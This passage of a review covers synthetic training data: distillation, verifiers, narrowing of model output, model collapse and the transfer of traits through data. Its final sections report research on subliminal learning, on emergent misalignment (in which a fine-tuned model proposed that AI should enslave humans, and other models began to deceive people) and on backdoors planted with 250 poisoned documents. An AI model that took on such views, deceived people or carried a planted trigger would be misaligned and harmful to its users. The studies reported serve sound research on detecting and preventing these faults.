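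The drop from 17% to 10% probably overstates how much knowledge the student model lost. The test accepts only exact matches, so a conversational answer can fail even if it contains the right name. The same rule may explain part of the gain from the synthetic questions, which trained the students to reply in a few words. Still, the broad imitation data didn't improve results on any of the benchmarks, including those for coding and general knowledge, while larger base models did better on all of them.

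Gudibande and colleagues also repeat other researchers' warning that training a student model on facts only the teacher has learned can teach the student to guess confidently. Filtering out errors can't prevent this, because the teacher's answers are correct.

### Training on written-out solutions

Since 2025, developers have often trained student models on a reasoning model's full solutions as well as its final answers. A student can reuse the steps on a new problem, whereas a single fact, such as who sang a song in a film, helps with few other questions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, collected 600,000 such solutions and kept only those that passed a check.

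Yu and colleagues tested how much checking the final answer matters. A small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems. A program accepted the 22,222 solutions with the right final answer and rejected the other 25,778. Some student models trained only on the accepted solutions and others only on the rejected ones. On five math tests, the models trained on rejected solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on accepted ones. The two groups scored within about a point of each other on general knowledge, science and programming.

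Their explanation is that students mainly learn to organise what they already know into steps, and a solution with one arithmetic error still shows how to do that. Two further results support this. After training on wrong solutions to a set of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 34.6% of those same problems, up from 13.1%, so it can't simply have memorised the wrong answers. Students also improved about as much when trained on problems they could already solve as when trained on a random selection.

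The comparison was slightly uneven. The teacher failed more often on hard problems, so the wrong solutions came from harder problems on average, and there were 16% more of them. Both differences could have hidden some harm from the wrong solutions. A student model can redo a faulty sum but can't work out a person's birthday, so the result also shouldn't be extended to facts.

Students still pick up a teacher's habits along with its methods. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that students trained on written-out reasoning used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models they started from. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that small students learn better from short solutions and don't always gain from the strongest teacher. More capable teachers aren't always better in pretraining either.

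### Data for a known weakness

A developer who knows a model's weaknesses can have a teacher model write training examples that target them. In the SYNTH dataset, one item in five shows the model refusing, correcting the question or hedging, because a student that sees only confident answers learns to answer everything. The largest model trained on SYNTH declined to describe 67% of 600 Wikipedia subjects that were not among the dataset's seeds, compared with 20% of those that were. OLMoE, which was trained on web text and takes similar compute to run, declined to describe 7% of the non-seed subjects.

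The SYNTH model still sometimes answered questions about unfamiliar subjects, and 38% of the claims in those answers that could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia were false. That was twice OLMoE's rate, but OLMoE had probably read about many of these subjects. The study didn't train a model on data without the refusals, so other features of the data may explain some of the difference between the two models.

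Targeted data can also address errors caused by rewording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that make another model fail. It starts from about 7,000 questions that the other model answers correctly, so any later mistake must come from the new wording. *CECOR* (2026) trains a model to correct false claims, using synthetic pairs of faulty and corrected statements. It then trains the model on false claims from fact-checking datasets, because a model trained only on planted errors may miss the errors people make.

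### What a verifier can and cannot check

A perfect verifier has a $c$ of 100%, so no wrong items remain however bad the teacher is. Even a teacher that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can produce clean data, though each item takes about 1,000 attempts. This is why synthetic data has worked so well in math and programming, where a program can check an answer, run the code or verify a formal proof. Developers can also reward a model directly for passing such checks, and *MI-Distillation* (2026) attributes large gains on complex math to this method. For arithmetic, SYNTH avoids the teacher's mistakes with about 3,000 problem templates. A program fills in new numbers and recomputes the answer.

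Most verifiers check less than a formal proof does. A program that compares final answers will accept a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, or a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. Tests for code cover only the inputs someone chose, so a faulty program can pass them, and repeated sampling makes this more likely. If a teacher model can't solve a problem but 2% of its faulty programs pass the tests, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will pass. Every program kept for that problem will be wrong.

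A verifier also doesn't check whether the question makes sense. It can confirm the number of trips in a plan to carry sand in a funnel, even though the plan is impossible because the sand would run out. For advice, summaries and most other writing, no program can decide whether the answer is right, so developers rely on people or grader models instead.

Filtering by success changes the mix of problems in the student's training data. With 16 attempts per problem, one that the teacher solves 90% of the time contributes about 14 solutions, while one that it solves 5% of the time contributes less than one on average. The student therefore trains least on the problems the teacher is worst at, unless the developer limits the number of solutions per problem and samples more attempts on the hard ones. Even then, checking solutions doesn't reveal which problems are missing from the data, such as the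 nearly finished boards in Bhatia's puzzle data. It also doesn't detect traits that the student picks up from the teacher through data that looks unrelated to them.

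## Loss of variety and repeated training on model output

Training data can be free of errors and still lack variety. If a teacher model writes 1,000 metaphors about time and 800 of them compare it to a river, a check for mistakes will accept them all, and a student model trained on them will learn to compare time to a river nearly always. If the student's output is then used to train another model, the less common metaphors can disappear.

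### Why models give narrow answers

If a thousand people ask one chatbot for a metaphor, they get samples from a single model instead of metaphors drawn from a thousand different lives. Post-training usually makes that model's output less varied. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites earlier findings that post-trained models write less diverse and less creative text than base models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to fine-tuning on example conversations, which vary much less than pretraining text.

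Human ratings can narrow the output further. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers that a base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove this preference. Its effect can be large. Training on a reward usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

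$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose all answers are equally good, but raters' preference for familiar ones adds $\alpha\ln p_0(y)$ to the reward. Then $p(y)$ is proportional to $p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha=\beta$, three answers that start at 60%, 30% and 10% end up with probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%.

Narrow output also affects reasoning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on examples raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k, as one would expect if the model tried fewer approaches. But post-training doesn't always narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, gave more varied answers than the data they were meant to match.

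### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers are to requests with no single right answer. The study took 100 such requests that people had sent to a chatbot and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and the paper describes 25 of these models in detail. An embedding model converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical answers and between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

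In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same nine-word answer. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 25 models' answers to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. They did not establish the cause, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from each other's models.

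Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so their similarity will be high even if their ideas differ. To measure this, they compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers by idea. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

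Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but the original pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as those from Schaeffer and colleagues. Style may explain part of the remaining difference, because each original pair came from a single model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of 43 models. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated requests only as a reference for the scale.

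The two groups also disagree about the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study and weaving in only 3.3%. The rest used many other comparisons. This correction makes the answers look more concentrated than the original description did.

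People, too, have compared time to a river since antiquity, so judging whether models are unusually narrow requires human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowd workers but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) does compare models with people, using standard creativity tests. Different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's answers did, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. This comparison is better evidence of narrow output than the similarity scores alone, though creativity tests differ from ordinary requests.

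A developer who wants varied data can reword the prompt, though this seems better at making a dominant answer less common than at producing new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. The most effective ones cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a grader model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the grader could classify fewer of the answers.

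### Rare cases in a single round

Sampling settings can remove rare cases from synthetic data as soon as the teacher writes it. Suppose a model is writing a radiology report and has reached the word that names the finding. It gives "normal" a probability of 70%, pneumonia 20%, fluid around the lungs 6%, and all rarer findings 4% together. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely options, stopping once their combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a top-p of 95%, the software keeps the first three, which add up to 96%, so the rarer findings will never appear, however many reports the model writes.

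Temperature, a setting that controls randomness, has a milder effect. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. If a finding has a probability of 1% and its only alternative has 99%, a temperature of 0.8 lowers the finding's probability to about 0.3%.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an experiment with clinical reports in which each model trained on the previous model's output for five generations. The researchers used GPT-2 and then the much larger Qwen3-8B, for which they set top-p to 95% and temperature to 0.8. The range of conditions in the reports shrank. Losing a rare condition would hardly change average accuracy, but it could make the model useless for a patient who has that condition.

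### Model collapse in the simplest case

Rare cases can disappear by chance even if software samples from the model's full distribution. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when this repeats over many generations of models, a process they call model collapse. Models lose the rare parts of the original distribution in the early stage, and by the late stage their output often has little variety and no longer resembles the original.

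An event with a probability of 0.001 has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample frequencies exactly will give it a probability of zero. If each later model trains only on the output of the one before it, the event never returns. If the event appears, its share may still be wrong, and the next round starts from that share. After enough rounds, only one outcome remains.

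*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. A huge dataset therefore protects common words but not facts it states only once. Whatever the dataset's size, each of those facts has a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset of the same size.

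For a quantity such as height, the loss appears as a shrinking spread. Suppose each model is a normal distribution that someone fits to $n$ samples from the previous model. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the samples as probable as possible, uses their mean $\bar x$ and the variance

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

This is slightly too low on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Its expected value is $(1-1/n)\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the distribution that produced the samples. Each round applies the same factor, so after $t$ rounds

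$$\mathbb E[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per round, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs with a large variance raise this average, so in half of all runs, less than about 13% would be left.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes each variance estimate right on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, the factors 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75, so the variance ends up 25% lower.

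Larger samples slow the loss of variance, and samples that grow fast enough keep it from becoming total. If round $t$ uses $n_t$ samples, the expected variance is a product of factors $1-1/n_t$, which stays above zero only if the sum of the $1/n_t$ is finite. When the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every round, that sum is 0.02, and about 98% of the variance remains indefinitely. When it grows by 100 every round, the variance still falls towards zero, but so slowly that about 95% remains after 100 rounds. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for this kind of model, collapse occurs with probability 1 unless the data grow fast enough or the old data remain in use.

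### The *Nature* experiment

Language models also make errors unrelated to sample size, because a network can't represent every distribution exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect in their 2024 *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. For each 64-token block of the articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They repeated the process for several generations.

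Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. It then rose by 20 to 28 points in later models that trained only on generated text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

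The later models wrote more of the text that the first model would have found very likely, but also some that it would never have written, so they were both losing variety and adding new errors. They got worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but even a 28-point rise in perplexity would bring them only to about 62, still much better than the 115 of OPT-125m before fine-tuning.

The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly variety disappears in practice. The models generated their text with beam search, which searches for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random and so favours common phrases from the first round. Shumailov and colleagues also tried penalising repeated phrases, but this made the later models worse.

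### Replacing data or adding to it

In both the derivation and the harsher version of the experiment, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new output to everything collected so far. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

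The models trained on accumulated data also had more data to train on. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained another series on equally large datasets that contained only the latest model's output. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered too. The later models were protected by a source that stayed the same from round to round, and it didn't have to be human, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories.

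A simple linear model shows why. If each round replaces the old data, it adds as much squared error as the first fit had, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round keeps the old data, the new batch in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total. Its random error moves the fit only $1/i$ as far, which adds $1/i^2$ of the first fit's squared error. Since the sum $1+1/4+1/9+\dots$ never exceeds 1.65, the total squared error stays below 1.65 times that of the first fit.

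| Training data in round $i$ | Error in the linear model after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Latest output only, always the same amount | 100 |
| Latest output only, $i$ times the original amount | 5.2 |
| Original data and all output so far | at most 1.6 |

In the middle row, round $i$ adds $1/i$, and the total grows without limit, but only as fast as a logarithm.

Rare details can disappear even when the average error stays below a limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. With accumulated data, the pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

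The guarantee also depends on the type of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. It also gives artificial examples outside those assumptions in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly despite the accumulated data.

### "Strong" collapse and the meaning of the word

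*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse result for training on a single dataset that mixes real and synthetic data. In its regression setting, replacing as little as 1% of the real data with synthetic data can stop the model from improving as the dataset grows.

Estimating an average shows how this can happen. Suppose 99% of the measurements are right on average and 1% come from a model whose values are 10 units too high. The estimate will be 0.1 too high however many measurements there are. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 10, the random error falls to the same size as this bias at 10,000 measurements, and after that more data of the same kind helps little.

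This result holds only when the synthetic data has a consistent error, its share of the dataset stays fixed as the dataset grows, and the training method can't correct for the difference between synthetic and real data. It doesn't require repeated rounds of training on model output, and it doesn't involve outputs narrowing to a single answer. It is consistent with the finding that mixing rewritten web pages into pretraining data can help, because the gain from cleaner text outweighs a small permanent error until the dataset is very large.

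Dohmatob and colleagues call this limit on improvement a collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that keeps growing. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that because of such conflicting definitions, people can disagree about whether the same results show collapse. For example, the error of 1.6 in the last row of the table is a collapse if the word means any lasting loss compared with the original model, but not if it means growth without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that researchers say which kind of damage they mean.

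### Repeated training with a filter

None of these results involves filtering the synthetic data, although developers normally check it before using it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds of training in which an outside checker accepts or rejects each item. The checker can be a person or a stronger model, and it may be imperfect.

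They proved their main results for linear regression, but a single number can illustrate the idea. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate is 8, and the checker accepts values close to 11. The model generates values around 8, and the checker rejects more of the low ones than the high ones, so the next estimate is higher. Each round adds some of the checker's information to the model, including its errors, so the estimate improves until it reaches 10 and then continues past it towards 11. A stricter checker changes how fast the estimate moves but not where it ends up.

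Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own filtered output 40 times. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, the digits became badly distorted and lost their variety. A grader model that shares the teacher's false beliefs would give a much worse result, because later students would move towards those beliefs. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this problem, but a model could still use fewer and fewer methods while producing only valid proofs.

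Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested filters on 7-billion-parameter language models over ten generations. They retrained the same base model in every generation, so any damage had to come from the data. Rare grammatical forms disappeared before common ones. The researchers also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so the training might have seemed to be working after three generations. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model rated best prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

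Repeated training can also affect a model's skills unevenly. A model that writes its own practice questions tends to write the kind it can already answer. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic math problems and estimated its mastery of separate skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model improved at problems about money and data, which it was already good at, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it had been weak.

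The proposed remedy, KITE, has the model write questions about its weak skills and keeps those where its answers vary moderately. On four reasoning tests, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for a standard method of generating questions and 71.9% for human data. The gains are small, and a stronger model supplied the checked answers for every method. The standard method also raised the average slightly, so the evidence for collapse here is the loss in particular skills rather than an overall decline.

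### How close training practice comes

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list several defences: keeping real data, limiting the share of synthetic data, sampling more widely, changing the training method and using watermarks to filter out model-written text. These address different causes. Keeping the original data limits the drift from round to round, while wider sampling helps keep answers that top-p would cut off. Watermarks identify text only from models that add them. The review also says that collapse is generally considered irreversible. This is true of a chain of models if the original text is lost, but a developer who still has that text can train a new model on it.

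Developers rarely use the training setups that lead to the fastest collapse. They keep their older text and add to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Even SYNTH, which consists entirely of synthetic text, is based on Wikipedia articles, and a later version could use the same articles. Developers also test new models and can discard any that are worse. Models have improved greatly since 2023 while developers have used more synthetic data, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse already under way.

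Web text is harder to control because developers often can't tell who wrote it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or changed. That figure is a projection, and it counts pages with any such text, so the share of words would be lower. An archive from before 2022 is free of chatbot text, but it lacks facts, slang and scientific results from later years. Developers have to get these from the mixed web or pay for human writing.

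On the web, many models also train on the output of many others, rather than in a single chain. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that in such a network, a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if that data comes from stable sources. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that using several different models reduces collapse. This will help less if the models give similar answers, as the models studied by Jiang and colleagues and by Wenger and Kenett did.

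A developer who keeps the original data and checks the additions is therefore more likely to lose rare cases than to get a model that writes nonsense about jackrabbits. To detect such losses, the developer can choose some rare conditions, names or dialects from the original data in advance, count how often they appear in each new dataset, and test the new model on them separately.

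## Traits and planted faults that pass through training data

A dataset can pass on traits that nobody would find by reading it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model told to love owls could pass this preference to another model trained only on lists of numbers the first had generated. They called this subliminal learning. Other experiments that year showed that training a model to write insecure code can change its answers about other subjects, and that a few hundred corrupted documents in the pretraining data can plant a fault in a model.

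### A preference carried by numbers

The experiment uses copies of one model. One copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it to love owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. Another copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt, and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A control student trains on lists from a copy that had no owl prompt.

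Nature Asia's press release on the study, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers, its student did too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

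*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) is a replication with open models that trained each student on 10,000 number lists and tested preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

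Reading the lists would not have revealed the preference. Given one list from a panda-loving teacher and one from a control, a simple classifier would tell which was which about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters slightly. If the student takes a small step that makes its outputs more like the teacher's, that step can't move its parameters in the opposite direction from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

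Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let the matrix $J$ record how strongly each output on the training inputs responds to each parameter. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

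$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. If the teacher took a small step that improved it at some task, the student's step also improves the student at that task.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose its liking for owls is $a+2b$ and the number it writes is $a+b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2, so its liking rises by 0.5 and its number by 0.3. A student that copies only the number raises both parameters by 0.15, because they affect the number equally. Its liking for owls rises by 0.45, although it has trained only on numbers. In a different model, the liking might be $a-2b$, and the student's training on numbers would lower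 it by 0.15.

The theorem covers only one training step and does not predict the size of the effect. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines longer training in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The removed part was tiny, so very small changes toward the teacher can add up over many steps.

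Planted faults sometimes barely transfer. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. In small convolutional networks, a common type for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect in language models to one direction in the model's internal activity. They measured the average shift in activity caused by a prompt such as "You love cats". When they added this shift to an unprompted model, it produced number lists that passed on the trait. Removing the shift from the prompted teacher nearly stopped the transfer. For some animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the shift didn't change Qwen's stated favourite, and Qwen students didn't pick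 up those preferences either.

### Where the transfer fails

The two-parameter example suggests that a preference should not pass between unrelated models, and the experiments mostly support this. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and a student from the same base model improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points after training on the answers. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control.

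Whether preferences transfer also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that open models picked up preferences when trained with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full training. But "artifact" is too dismissive as a general description, since developers use LoRA widely and all the student's parameters were trained in the digit experiment.

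Nief and colleagues also found that a preference often appeared only when the system prompt in the test matched the one in training. The table shows how often Qwen student models named wolves after training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, at one add-on size.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
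|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A tester who used no system prompt would have seen rates between 12.9% and 16.0% and could have concluded that the three students were nearly the same.

### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

The owl experiment hid a trait in harmless data, whereas Betley and colleagues used openly faulty data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. In some of these answers, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call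 this spread to unrelated questions emergent misalignment.

Two controls help to explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. What the model learned therefore depended on both the code and whether the request made an insecure answer appropriate.

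Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this as a remedy by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaving it out when they tested the model. The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. They argue that because the instruction already makes bad answers likely, training changes the model's general behaviour less.

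The effect also appears outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and even math, but not by training on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a reviewer to notice, had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. In mixtures of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

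Two differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that students trained on wrong math solutions were almost as accurate as those trained on correct ones. The earlier study's wrong solutions were failed attempts, whereas OpenAI had a model write wrong answers on purpose. The earlier study also measured accuracy, and a student can stay accurate while its behaviour in other conversations changes.

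Even harmless training data can lead to some misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues found this after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on data of this kind.

Such rates depend heavily on the questions and the grader. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, after training them on each of 13 datasets. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase, which confirms that the bad answers caused the effect. Models with the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways, so a developer who tests only for dangerous advice could miss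 a model that has started to deceive people.

### Competing explanations

The OpenAI team's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and training on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. They found a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in models trained on bad data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination.

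Giordani argues instead that the new training wears away the effects of earlier post-training. As evidence, he shows that a Qwen model trained on insecure code assigns about the same probability to a harmful reply as the base model does. Losing earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI team found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

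Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the evil-character explanation of emergent misalignment. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each prompt was to the training data, and found that closer prompts drew more harmful answers after training (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). Changing the format of the training data, for example from medical advice to code with the same content, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

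This account predicts where the fault will appear, and the persona account describes what it looks like, so both could be partly right. But Li and colleagues also found that the internal change in a model trained on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the change in one trained on bad medical advice, so a single "evil" direction is unlikely to explain every case.

The effect may also be easier to cause than to remove permanently. In the OpenAI experiments, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

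### A few hundred corrupted documents

Someone can also plant a fault deliberately by corrupting a small number of pretraining documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant the fault, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, which would be an enormous number of documents for a large model.

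The planted behaviour was narrow and easy to measure, since the model produced gibberish after a particular phrase and otherwise wrote normally. In smaller experiments, including one in which a phrase made the model switch from English to German, the number of corrupted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, a much larger model, or a fault that has to survive all of post-training.

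### Checking the source, the teacher and the student

The corrupted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the other documents were about as long, roughly one in 620,000 was corrupt, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one. A reader could check every item in the owl lists and find nothing wrong.

A developer therefore needs to record which website or supplier each document came from, or which model wrote it and with what instructions. The teacher's love of owls is obvious from its system prompt but not from its lists. The teaching control shows why a developer should keep the request along with the answer. If a supplier turns out to be unreliable, these records also let the developer remove all its documents and retrain. However, none of these studies tested record-keeping as a defence, and the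 records can't help with a fault in a source that everyone trusts.

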